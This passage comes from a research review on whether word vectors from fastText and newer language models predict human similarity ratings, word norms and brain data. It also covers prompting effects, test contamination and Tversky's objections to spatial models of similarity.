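The projections capture differences among ordinary items as well as extreme ones, such as whales and mice. Grand and colleagues tested whether a few extreme items alone had produced the good correlations. They took the 32 combinations with significant results and removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings from each. The median correlation fell from .61 to .47. Some drop was inevitable because the remaining items differed less and people rated them less consistently.

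### Predicting word norms by regression

Semantic projection uses human ratings only to check the result. Regression uses them to find the direction in the first place. It predicts a word's rating from a weighted sum of the numbers x in its vector:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₀₀x₃₀₀

With this many weights, the equation can reproduce the ratings of 300 words almost perfectly even if the ratings are random. Researchers therefore use cross-validation. They might divide the words into five groups, fit the weights to four, and predict the ratings in the fifth. They repeat this until every group has been the test group once.

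Many also use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(rating − predicted rating)² + λΣb²

A larger λ keeps the weights smaller, so the equation fits less of the noise. If researchers chose the λ that does best on the test words, those words would influence the fit. Nested cross-validation avoids this by splitting the training words again to choose λ.

The usual score is the proportion of variance explained in the test words:

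R² = 1 − Σ(rating − predicted rating)² / Σ(rating − average rating)²

In *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2021), fastText vectors explained 55% of the variance in the ratings. Random vectors scored −.73, which is worse than guessing the average rating for every word, which would score 0.

The data were ratings of 534 words on 65 kinds of experience, such as colour, pain, music and social contact. Jeffrey Binder and colleagues chose these kinds because neuroscientists had linked each to specialised processing in the brain. On a scale from 0 to 6, *dog* scored 5.4 for vision and 0.4 for thinking, while *love* scored 0.8 for vision and 4.5 for thinking.

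For their main tests, Chersoni and colleagues left out one word at a time and predicted its ratings on 65 features from a regression fitted to the other 533 words. With fastText vectors, the predictions for a feature correlated with people's ratings at .75 on average. The researchers also compared each word's predicted ratings with the real ratings of all 534 words. The right word was the closest match 20% of the time and among the ten closest 70% of the time. BERT did slightly better, with 30% and 76%.

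The vectors best predicted ratings of thinking, causes, social life and taste. They were less accurate for most of the other bodily senses, and features of space and time were particularly hard to predict.

### Extracting a property and using it

A successful regression shows that a program can extract a property from the vectors, but not that people store the property in that form, or even that the property has much effect on the cosines. The regression finds whichever combination of the 300 numbers best predicts the ratings, and that combination may account for very little of the difference between two vectors.

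The regression may also use something that is only correlated with the property. For example, most words with high taste ratings are probably names of foods. Vectors that separate food from everything else would then predict taste ratings quite well, even if they contained no information about how particular foods taste.

Semantic projection has an advantage here because the researcher fixes the direction before seeing any ratings. Grand and colleagues go further and argue that people keep track of which words occur together, that these patterns contain information about size and danger, and that people's knowledge of words must therefore contain it too.

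People may be unable to learn the size of animals from language even if the GloVe vectors capture it. The vectors were trained on 42 billion words, which Wingfield and Connell estimate is equivalent to 2,000 years of exposure to language. The patterns in one person's experience of language may be too weak to reveal size, and even someone who had stored the right patterns might have no way to work out size from them.

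### Vectors from text, behaviour and the brain

*Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (Hussain, Mata and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 sets of word vectors to find out which properties are easier to extract from which kind of data. Ten sets came from text, including three fastText models. Ten came from behaviour, such as free associations, ratings of bodily experience, and choices of the odd one out among three pictures. All but one of the other six came from brain recordings made while people read or listened to sentences, and the remaining one came from eye movements during reading.

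Cosines were computed between all pairs of words within each set of vectors, then correlated between sets. The correlation averaged .41 between two text sets, .22 between two behaviour sets, and .20 between a text set and a behaviour set. The different kinds of behaviour therefore had little more in common with each other than with text, so it would be a mistake to treat behaviour as one kind of information.

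Hussain and colleagues then used regression with nested cross-validation to predict 292 sets of word norms, which they grouped into 27 categories. The median R² was .38 for text vectors, .22 for behaviour vectors and −.04 for brain vectors. This comparison favours text because the behaviour sets generally covered fewer words, which left less data to fit the regression.

In a second test, Hussain and colleagues used the same words for every set of vectors. They took the two best text sets, word2vec trained on news and fastText trained on Common Crawl, and the best behaviour set, which was based on word associations. They predicted the norms from the two text sets together, and then from one text set together with the associations. Both versions combine two sets of vectors, so the associations can't gain an advantage just by adding more numbers. The table shows the significant differences in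 R². A positive number means that adding the associations worked better than adding the second text set.

| Property | Difference in R² |
|---|---|
| Dominance (how far people feel in control) | +.08 |
| Arousal (how exciting or calming the word is) | +.07 |
| Valence (how pleasant the word is) | +.05 |
| Particular emotions | +.04 |
| Goals and needs | +.04 |
| Bodily action | +.03 |
| Social and moral relevance | +.03 |
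| Frequency, familiarity, age at which people learn the word | −.04 |
| Diversity of meanings or contexts | −.04 |
| Lexical decision | −.06 |

Word associations were most useful for emotion, and a second text set was most useful for properties related to word frequency. The frequency result is unsurprising, because training adjusts a common word's vector far more often than a rare word's. The differences are all modest, so text vectors already contain a good deal of emotional information. This fits the finding by Aeschbach and colleagues that fastText predicts ratings of single words well, although association-based vectors predict the similarity of word pairs much better.

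The poor results for the brain vectors are weak evidence about the brain. The recordings covered 579 to about 7,500 words, and in many cases there were almost as many measurements per word as words to learn from. In addition, the experimenters recorded responses to whole sentences, so isolating the response to a single word required crude assumptions, such as a fixed four-second delay in blood flow.

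### Adding pictures and emotional ratings

Researchers can also find out what text vectors lack by adding information and checking whether the cosines improve. De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues (2021) did this in *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind*, using a CBOW model trained on about 2 billion words and association-based vectors.

For concrete words, they added 2,048 numbers from a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, averaged over at least 50 pictures of each kind of object. For abstract words, they added nine numbers from people's ratings of valence, arousal and dominance. They scaled both vectors to length 1, multiplied them by weights w and 1 − w, and joined them end to end. The cosine between two words is then a weighted average of the separate cosines:

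combined cosine = (w² × cos_text + (1 − w)² × cos_added) / (w² + (1 − w)²)

De Deyne and colleagues showed 40 people sets of three concrete words from a single category, such as *falcon*, *flamingo* and *penguin*, and asked them to pick the two most related. Another 40 people did the same with abstract words, such as *bliss*, *madness* and *paranoia*. They also used existing ratings of word pairs. One dataset has separate ratings for similarity in meaning and similarity in appearance. It includes pairs within a category, such as dove and pigeon, as well as pairs like dove and butterfly. The table gives the correlations with people's judgments.

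| Judgments | Added | Text alone | Text with addition | Associations alone | Associations with addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of three, concrete | Pictures | .64 | .75 | .76 | .81 |
| Sets of three, abstract | Emotion | .62 | .74 | .82 | .82 |
| Meaning, all pairs | Pictures | .73 | .82 | .84 | .87 |
| Meaning, same category | Pictures | .46 | .61 | .64 | .68 |
| Appearance, all pairs | Pictures | .59 | .75 | .73 | .79 |
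| Appearance, same category | Pictures | .35 | .68 | .52 | .69 |
| SimLex-999, abstract pairs | Emotion | .43 | .64 | .67 | .74 |
| SimVerb-3500, abstract verbs | Emotion | .28 | .47 | .65 | .69 |

Adding pictures to text vectors improved their predictions of human similarity ratings most for pairs from the same category. Text easily distinguishes birds from insects but provides much less information about how a dove differs from a pigeon. This probably helps explain why word2vec cosines predicted bird similarity so poorly in Richie and colleagues' ratings. Benchmarks such as MEN largely mask this weakness because they mix pairs from many categories. On MEN, pictures raised the text vectors' correlation with human ratings only from .79 to .82.

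The results for abstract words are more surprising, because people are thought to learn these words mainly through language. On the abstract pairs in SimLex-999, the nine emotional ratings alone correlated at .51 with people's similarity judgments, compared with .43 for the text vectors.

Some of this gain may come from opposites such as *smart* and *dumb*, which text vectors place close together. Pleasantness ratings separate these two words because one is a compliment and the other an insult. On the abstract pairs of another dataset, MTurk-771, emotional ratings brought no significant improvement. Over 90% of the words in that dataset have middling pleasantness ratings, so they differ little in emotion.

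These gains also show that being able to extract a property from the vectors can differ greatly from using it in the cosine. In the regressions by Hussain and colleagues, valence was among the properties that vectors predicted best, but adding valence and the other emotional ratings still greatly improved the text cosines for abstract words. Text vectors seem to contain a good deal of emotional information that the ordinary cosine underweights. Association-based cosines apparently give it more weight, since emotional ratings added nothing to them on the abstract sets of three.

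De Deyne and colleagues chose the weight w that best fit each dataset, which slightly exaggerates the gains. However, fitting a single weight can't account for improvements of .10 or more, and they found similar improvements when they replaced their text model with GloVe. A more serious complication is that neither the emotional nor the visual data are raw experience. The emotional data are human judgments, and the picture network had learned from photographs that people had labelled with object names, so it may have supplied knowledge of human categories as well as of appearance.

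In *Seeing the advantage*, Merkx, Frank and Ernestus tested whether learning from pictures helps word vectors predict people's response times. They trained a network to match 123,287 photographs with their captions, which total about 6 million words, and extracted a vector for each word. Because captions describe what is visible, their text alone might have produced any benefit. To control for this, the researchers also trained fastText on the captions without the pictures.

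Merkx and colleagues then predicted response times in the Semantic Priming Project with a regression that included both the caption fastText and the released Common Crawl fastText. Adding cosines from the picture network still improved the fit, by a highly significant but tiny amount. The reported test statistic of 47.3 for 18,326 data points corresponds to about 0.3% of the remaining variance. The pictures may not account for all of this improvement, because the network's design also differs from fastText's.

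### Experience in brain activity

Most of this evidence comes from people's deliberate ratings, which may exaggerate the role of appearance or emotion if people call up a mental picture or a feeling before they answer. Brain imaging can test whether such information is active when people aren't asked about it.

De Deyne and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wang and colleagues (2017) scanned people judging how familiar words were, then compared the brain activity with text vectors and with ratings of experience, including valence, arousal and social interaction. The text vectors and the experience ratings were related to activity in different areas, and the emotional ratings to areas that process emotion. The main pattern of variation in brain activity across abstract words correlated with the experience ratings, most strongly with valence, but not with the text vectors.

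This is good evidence that the brain's response to abstract words involves more than text vectors capture. The text vectors had their own brain correlates, though, so it doesn't show that they are irrelevant. Chersoni and colleagues cite a study by Carota and colleagues (2017) in which text-based similarity between action words matched the similarity of the brain activity the words evoked. Such a match doesn't prove that the brain stores anything like word vectors, because it could arise partly from language reflecting what people do with their bodies.

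### Perceptual knowledge from language

Text contains information about the physical world, despite the poor results for birds. A program trained only on text can order many animals by size. Grand and colleagues cite studies showing that people blind from birth also acquire some visual knowledge, including which colours are similar, how actions that involve movement are related, and how *look*, *see* and *glance* differ in meaning.

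Language is the obvious source of blind people's knowledge about colour, which can't be touched or heard. It is a less obvious source of their knowledge about movement, because they move themselves and can feel and hear other things moving. The studies show that people can learn about colour and movement without sight, but they don't show that people learn this from the patterns of word use that fastText records. Parents and teachers also explain colours to blind children directly.

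Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that language models can reproduce the associations people make between colours and adjectives. But they consider such findings incomplete, because the studies looked only at language and didn't compare it with other sources of knowledge, such as vision.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words on a wider range of properties. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. The models matched people best on properties such as valence and concreteness, less well on sensory properties, and worst on links with parts of the body, such as the hand or foot. The models trained on images did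 better on properties related to vision.

Xu and colleagues' results agree with the pattern Chersoni and colleagues found in much simpler vectors. But the comparison between models can't isolate the effect of images, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. All four models are also old, so their failures don't show the limits of what a program can learn from text.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, suggests that part of the problem is extracting the information. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which fine-tuning a model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its ratings of sensory and bodily properties. The extra training may have helped the model use information it already had, as the weights in a regression do. It may also have taught the model something new about people's ratings, so the improvement alone doesn't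 show how much information the original text contained.

### Similar directions in language models

Lines between opposites also exist inside large language models. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first look up a stored vector for each one. At this stage, a token has the same vector in every sentence, as a word does in fastText. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) applied a version of semantic projection to these vectors.

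Researchers defined 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, using ten pairs of opposites for each. They scored 301 words on each scale by the cosine between the word's vector and the scale's direction, so that a word couldn't get an extreme score just because its vector was long. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the scores correlated with human ratings at between .3 and .7, depending on the scale. Llama and Qwen models gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

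Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that ratings on dozens of scales mostly reduce to three dimensions: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. In the Gemma models, three dimensions likewise accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in the scores. One was clearly good–bad and another was roughly active–passive. The remaining one, which included scales such as *bland*–*savory* and *blank*–*colorful*, was closer to vividness than to strength.

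Kozlowski and colleagues also changed the vectors and observed the effect on the model's answers. For example, moving the vector for *winter* towards *beautiful* made the model more likely to answer *kind* when asked whether it associated winter more with *kind* or *cruel*. Across all pairs of scales, such side effects were larger when the two scales had more similar directions. The model's answers therefore depend on these directions, whereas a regression can only show that the information is available. Nobody can edit a person's knowledge of a word in this way, so the evidence that people use such directions remains indirect.

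Overlap between lines also complicates semantic projection. A kind–cruel line may predict ratings of kindness mainly because it separates good things from bad ones. Grand and colleagues found an average cosine of only .095 between lines for different features, but a few pairs could still overlap heavily. A researcher can add each word's good–bad score to the regression to test whether the kind–cruel score still helps predict the ratings.

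## How vectors from large language models compare with fastText

fastText dates from 2016, and language models have improved enormously since then. Vectors from newer models match people's ratings of strict similarity much better than fastText vectors do. On relatedness, the newer vectors are at best slightly ahead and often behind, and fastText also beat OpenAI's embedding models in Rojewska's study of priming. Much depends on how a researcher gets a word's vector out of the newer model.

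### No single vector for a word

A contextual model starts with a stored vector for each token, then passes it through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer changes the vector according to the tokens around that token (in GPT-type models, only those before it). *Bank* therefore gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about money. To compute a cosine between *car* and *bicycle*, a researcher has to choose among many vectors for each word.

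A language model gives a word different vectors in different contexts, and no single one can replace the rest. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that in every layer of three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, one fixed vector per word accounted for less than 5% of the variation in that word's vectors, on average.

Context doesn't move all word vectors in the same direction either, so a researcher can't simply subtract its effect. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 words into a neutral phrase and into phrases that drew attention to, for example, their sensory properties or the feelings they evoke. The main direction of change explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in how the vectors moved. The vectors for concrete words moved in more similar directions than those for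 abstract words.

### Getting one vector anyway

The simplest solution is to use the stored vector, before any layer has changed it. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted the 50,265 stored vectors of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, into 200 clusters. In 67 of them, the words were clearly related in meaning, such as words for clothing, body parts or time zones. But a common word has several stored vectors, because *dog*, *Dog*, *DOG* and *dog* with a space in front are different tokens. Many rarer words have no vector of their own, because the model splits them into pieces.

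fastText predicted brain activity better than multilingual BERT in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026). The average score was .020 for fastText, .016 for multilingual BERT's stored vectors and .014 for vectors from its last layer. All three scores are tiny, and although fastText beat the stored vectors in 283 of 416 brain regions, the difference was significant in only 24.

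A researcher can also run the word through the model and take its vector from a later layer. The input can be the word alone, a fixed question such as "What is the meaning of the word dog?", or a set of ordinary sentences that contain the word. With N sentences, the word's vector is the average

u_w = (r(w, c₁) + r(w, c₂) + … + r(w, c_N)) / N

where r(w, c) is the vector of word w in sentence c.

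*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) compared these three inputs in ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. It used ridge regression to predict 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and lexical decision time. The score for each property was the variance explained minus the variance explained when the values were shuffled at random. Adding context raised the median score by .11 and helped with every property. Averages over 50 sentences worked better than the fixed question. The last layer, which many researchers use by default, was not the best for any property in any model.

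A drawback of averaging a word's vectors across sentences is that it blends the word's senses and topics, much as fastText does. *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (2020) therefore proposes averaging the vectors from only some of the sentences. Different Wikipedia sentences about bananas highlight different properties, some of which matter more to the word's general meaning than others.

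Early comparisons of language-model vectors with fastText gave conflicting results. In the 2019 tests, static vectors derived from ELMo and BERT often beat GloVe and fastText. In 2022, researchers trained 44 static models, including fastText, on the same 3.9 billion words and compared them with BERT vectors averaged over up to ten sentences per word. The best static models won on most tests of words out of context, sometimes by 20 points. The researchers attributed the earlier results to poorly tuned static vectors. BERT did win on SimLex-999, a test of strict similarity, with a correlation of .55, and newer language models have kept that advantage.

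### When every pair has a high cosine

Contextual vectors tend to point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025), random pairs of words had higher cosines in LLaMA and OpenAI's ADA than in word2vec or GloVe. Suppose that every vector is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, at right angles to it. If the individual parts of two words are perpendicular, the words have nothing of their own in common, yet their cosine is

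(3 × 3 + 0) / (√10 × √10) = .9

Subtracting the shared part reduces the cosine to 0. In this example, the subtraction leaves the order of word pairs unchanged, so it wouldn't affect a rank correlation with human ratings. In real models, some words contain more of the shared part than others, so the order can change. In practice, researchers subtract the average of all the words' vectors.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) made this correction before comparing fastText with eight language models on 5,000 common English nouns. Across 500,000 word pairs, a language model's cosines correlated on average at only .20 with fastText's, but at .74 with the average cosines of the other seven language models. Most random pairs of nouns are unrelated, so the low correlation with fastText could partly reflect meaningless differences between unrelated pairs. But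 fastText also differed from the language models on close neighbours. On average, only 15% of a word's five nearest neighbours in a language model were also among its five nearest in fastText, compared with about half in the other language models.

Part of the agreement among language models may come from giving them all the same prompt. The correlation of .74 is the mean over four kinds of input, and it fell to .57 when the researchers averaged vectors over ordinary sentences instead. fastText and newer models clearly arrange words differently, but this comparison includes no human ratings, so it can't show which arrangement is closer to people's judgments.

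### What a short prompt does

Dedicated embedding models turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search. They accept a single word as a text, although they have probably learned mostly from sentences. In December 2025, Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tested seven of them on SimLex-999, WordSim-353 and MEN with eight versions of each word:

- the bare word
- the word with a space before it, after it or on both sides
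- "the word dog"
- "word: dog"
- "meaning: dog"
- "Represent the semantic concept: dog"

The table gives the Spearman correlations with human ratings for the bare word, for "meaning:" and for whichever of the eight versions did best. The fastText scores come from earlier work.

| Model | SimLex-999, bare | SimLex-999, "meaning:" | SimLex-999, best | MEN, bare | MEN, "meaning:" | MEN, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
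| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | .502 | .671 | .671 | .739 | .836 | .836 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | .566 | .628 | .654 | .784 | .794 | .855 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | .600 | .667 | .692 | .749 | .739 | .759 |
| Voyage voyage-3 | −.071 | .457 | .587 | .096 | .672 | .826 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | .536 | .569 | .576 | .774 | .765 | .805 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | .568 | .641 | .650 | .738 | .798 | .819 |
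| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | .286 | .530 | .567 | .439 | .661 | .708 |
| fastText | .42 | | | .81 | | |

On SimLex-999, the other static vectors that Ranjan lists scored .37 (GloVe), .44 (word2vec) and .48 (LexVec). On MEN, they scored .74, .74 and .81, respectively. The best newer model beat LexVec, the best of these, by .21 on SimLex-999 but by less than .05 on MEN.

Even that small lead on MEN depends on choosing the prompt after seeing the scores. With the single prompt "meaning:", all seven models beat fastText on SimLex-999, but only one beat it on MEN. With bare words as input, none matched fastText on MEN. A psychologist who replaced fastText with one of these models and still used bare words would probably get worse predictions of relatedness.

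Ranjan's main explanation for the effect of prompts is that they signal that the word's meaning is what matters. But they don't always help. The highest score on SimLex-999 came from Cohere's model with the prompt "Represent the semantic concept:", but the same prompt lowered that model's score on WordSim-353 from .715 to .649.

Putting a space before a word can change a model's scores because some models have different tokens for *cat* with and without the space. Adding it raised Qwen's SimLex-999 score from .286 to .495 and cut the larger OpenAI model's WordSim-353 score from .723 to .551. Three of the seven models apparently remove extra spaces before processing the text, so their scores hardly changed.

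Static vectors can do well on SimLex-999 if they contain information from other sources. Numberbatch, which combines static vectors with a hand-built network of facts, scored .64 on SimLex-999 and .86 on MEN. The vectors that De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro built from word associations reached .70 on SimLex-999, about the same as the best embedding model with its best prompt. Giving each word one vector therefore doesn't have to lead to a score as low as fastText's.

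### Asking the model for a rating

A researcher can also give a language model the instructions that human raters received and ask it for a rating, instead of extracting a vector. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, did this with GPT-4. Its ratings correlated with the human averages at .86 on SimLex-999 and .81 on the verb pairs of SimVerb-3500, far above the correlations for any cosines in Ranjan's comparison. The correlations were lower for some properties of single words, such as iconicity (.59), the degree to which a word's form resembles its meaning.

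*Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models* (De Deyne, 2024) tested GPT-4 on the sets of three words from the earlier experiments on associations, pictures and emotion. GPT-4 rated each pair within a set from 0 to 20, and De Deyne compared the ratings with people's choices of the most related pair. The table shows the correlations alongside those from the earlier experiments.

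| Sets of three | CBOW | Associations | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words, such as *cloud*, *tennis*, *surgeon* | .52 | .74 | .84 |
| Concrete words from one category | .64 | .76 | .81 |
| Abstract words from one category | .62 | .82 | .77 |

GPT-4 beat CBOW throughout but did not beat the association-based vectors on abstract words. For the unrelated words, comparing GPT-4 with CBOW overstates the advance over static vectors, because a count model trained on the same text had reached .65.

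A prompt can specify which kind of relation a large language model should judge, but a fastText cosine can't be adjusted in this way. In De Deyne's instructions, the example pair *cold* and *hot* deserved 19 out of 20 for relatedness but only 4 for similarity. With these instructions, GPT-4's relatedness ratings contributed more to predicting choices among unrelated words, and its similarity ratings contributed more to predicting choices within concrete categories.

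GPT-4 still had difficulty with fine distinctions within a category. De Deyne cites a study by Han and colleagues in which GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at only .38 to .60 for 13 categories, including birds, fruit and clothing. The correlations were higher only for mammals, vehicles and weapons.

Direct ratings can also cover many properties at once. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five language models rate 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten properties, including motor experience, space, emotion and animacy. Each model rated every word five times, and the repeated ratings were fairly consistent, with correlations of .75 to .89.

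Hong and colleagues then measured the difference between each pair of properties as 1 minus the cosine between their two lists of 766 ratings. This gave 45 values for people and 45 for each model. The values for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were all closer to the human values than GPT-3.5's were. Models that the researchers ranked as larger also rated most individual properties more like people did, but there was no significant trend for emotion or animacy. The ranking relies on outside estimates of the models' sizes, so the trend is only a rough guide to the effect of scale.

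The study tests whether properties go together in the same way for people and models, so its results aren't comparable with SimLex-999 scores. It also doesn't include fastText. All five models are well behind current ones, so the remaining differences may have shrunk.

Models' ratings are more trustworthy for some properties than for others. People rated *bicycle* 6.81 for concreteness and *bid* 3.42 in the norms that *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) uses. GPT-4o gave them 7 and 2.96, while a model with 3 billion parameters gave them nearly equal ratings, 4.73 and 4.50. In *To Words and Beyond* (2026), language models' estimates of how memorable words and sentences are did not correlate with the human data. Fine-tuning on a few hundred human examples generally brought the models' estimates into line with people's. A small sample of human ratings is therefore worth collecting even when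 a model supplies the rest.

### Why the gain depends on the task

The difference between SimLex-999 and MEN probably comes largely from what the models learn to do. fastText learns which words occur near each other, so association helps to determine its cosines. Many embedding models instead learn to bring matching texts together, with a loss such as

loss = −log[e^(cos(a, p)/τ) / (e^(cos(a, p)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(a, n)/τ))]

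Here a is a text, p is a text that matches it, the texts n don't match it, and τ is a small constant. The loss falls as the cosine between a and p rises above the cosines between a and the texts n. Some open models train on sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. Such pairs can teach a model to separate *hot* from *cold*, which fastText's training never does. Companies such as OpenAI don't publish their training methods, so it is uncertain how much such training explains their models' scores.

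Earlier language models also had an advantage in similarity. *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models* (2021) found that ELMo and BERT vectors reflect similarity more than relatedness. BERT learns to fill gaps in sentences, and words that fit the same gap are often alike in meaning. This training would help on SimLex-999 but not with related but dissimilar pairs such as *car* and *petrol*. fastText also already scored high on MEN, which left newer models less room to improve.

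Neither explanation has much bearing on priming. BGE-M3 only slightly outperformed fastText on German ratings, so newer models don't always model similarity much better. The wording of the input could matter as much for the priming and German results as it did in Ranjan's tests, so these results are weak evidence of how well newer models can perform at best.

### Test items in the training data

The SimLex-999 ratings have been public since 2014, and *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives the download address. GPT-4's training data may therefore have included the ratings it had to predict. Trott's .86 could reflect both skill at judging similarity and some memorization of the ratings.

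Language models can memorise published tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall questions and scoring rules, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. These results make it hard to dismiss the possibility that GPT-4 had memorised SimLex-999, though they don't prove that it had.

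Contamination is a smaller problem for cosines than for ratings that a model gives directly. If a file listing *smart*, *dumb* and their rating were in fastText's corpus, training would treat the two words as neighbours and the rating as another nearby token, so the low rating would not move their vectors apart. An embedding model also processes each word separately, so it can't retrieve a memorised rating for the pair, although training on the rated pairs could still have shaped its vectors. For a model that gives ratings directly, the safest test is a new set of word pairs that people rate after the model's training ends.

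### When fastText is still a sensible choice

Newer models are the better choice for measuring strict similarity between English words, as long as the researcher fixes the prompt in advance or checks the model's ratings against people's. For other purposes, fastText still has practical advantages, even though newer models score better on SimLex-999.

A downloaded fastText file always gives the same cosines, so another laboratory can repeat an analysis exactly. However, a company can change or withdraw a commercial language model. Open models that researchers can download are as stable as fastText, but their training text is often unknown.

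Researchers can also train fastText themselves on a corpus they know. *TextEssence* (2021), a tool for comparing how words are used in different corpora, relies on static vectors because training them several times takes little computation and they reflect only the chosen text. A contextual model also reflects its earlier training data. This difference matters to anyone who wants to know what a person could have learned from subtitles or schoolbooks.

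The amount of computation matters most when a study needs many pairs. A list of 5,000 words contains about 12.5 million pairs. Rating them all would take at least 12.5 million answers from a language model, and averaging each word's vector over 50 sentences would take 250,000 runs of a contextual model. With fastText, a laptop can look up 5,000 vectors and compute all the cosines in seconds.

fastText also covers many languages for which there are few human ratings to test a newer model or a prompt. Its letter n-grams record a good deal of grammar in languages with many word forms. In Orzechowska and Baayen's study of Polish words, fastText was on average 10.5 percentage points more accurate than word2vec.

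Researchers still use fastText alongside newer models. *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space* (2026) uses a separate fastText model for each language as its baseline and repeats the analysis with embedding models from Google and Qwen. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses fastText to measure how close each word is to its context, and relates this closeness to the probabilities that language models assign to words. A measure taken from one of those language models would not have been independent of the predictions being studied.

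## Whether distance between vectors can stand for distance in the mind

Researchers nearly always compare word vectors by cosine, whichever model produced them. Using cosine to measure similarity in the mind assumes that people's sense of similarity behaves like closeness in a space. Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of Similarity* that it does not, and in much of the later dispute about word vectors, researchers repeat or answer his objections.

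### What a distance has to satisfy

Mathematicians call d a distance only if it meets these conditions for all points a, b and c:

- Minimality: d(a, b) ≥ d(a, a) = 0
- Symmetry: d(a, b) = d(b, a)
- Triangle inequality: d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c)

Minimality implies that every object is equally similar to itself. Tversky pointed out that people call some pairs of identical stimuli "the same" more reliably than other identical pairs. He considered this only a mild problem for spatial models.

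Tversky thought symmetry was plainly false. He drew up 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other, and asked 69 Israeli students which country they would name first when saying that one was similar to the other. For one pair, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three preferred the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of the pairs on a 20-point scale, one group in each order. Ratings were significantly higher when the more prominent country came second, though he doesn't report by how many points.

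The same asymmetry appeared in a task that didn't ask people for their opinion about similarity. Thirty-two people saw two letters flash on a noisy screen and judged whether they were identical. One letter, the standard, stayed the same for a block of trials. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

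Tversky used an example to argue against the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly similar. This doesn't refute the inequality, because ratings have no natural zero, so we can add a constant k to every dissimilarity. That adds k to the dissimilarity between Jamaica and Russia but 2k to the sum of the other two, so the inequality holds once k is large enough.

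The triangle inequality can be tested only with a further assumption. Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, assumed that distances add up along a straight line, which fixes the constant. They used drawings, such as schematic faces and house plants, that varied in two separate ways. Their feature-based theory predicts that drawings differing in both ways will seem further apart than the inequality allows. Even defenders of spatial models accept that these experiments found violations.

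### What the conditions demand of a cosine

A cosine can't escape the first two conditions. Every word has a cosine of 1 with itself, and cos(a, b) always equals cos(b, a). The triangle inequality applies to the angle between vectors, and it gives the cosine a lower limit:

cos(a, c) ≥ cos(a, b) × cos(b, c) − sin(a, b) × sin(b, c)

Many studies use 1 − cosine as a distance, but it can violate the triangle inequality. Two vectors 45 degrees apart are at distance .29, and a second 45-degree step in the same direction leads to a vector at distance 1 from the first, which is more than the two steps combined.

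| Cosine of a with b, and of b with c | Lowest possible cosine of a with c |
|---|---|
| .90 | .62 |
| .80 | .28 |
| .70 | −.02 |
| .55 | −.40 |

The cosines between words a and b and between b and c limit how low the cosine between a and c can be, but this limit only matters when both are high. In the English part of Buchanan and colleagues' priming data, fastText gave the related pairs an average cosine of .55. If a and b have that cosine, and so do b and c, the cosine between a and c can still be zero.

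Rank correlations, the usual score for rating studies, weaken the constraint further. If S is any symmetric table of desired similarities among n words, with zeros on the diagonal, then for a small enough positive ε the table I + εS is a possible table of cosines for n vectors in n dimensions, and it ranks the pairs exactly as S does. Vectors of 300 numbers can therefore reproduce any symmetric ranking of the pairs among 300 words. If fastText ranks a few hundred words badly, the cause is where training has placed the vectors, not the triangle inequality.

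### Features instead of points

Tversky proposed that people compare sets of features. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. When people judge how similar a is to b, Tversky supposed, they attend mainly to a, so α is larger than β. Subtracting the two directions gives

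S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β) × [f(B − A) − f(A − B)]

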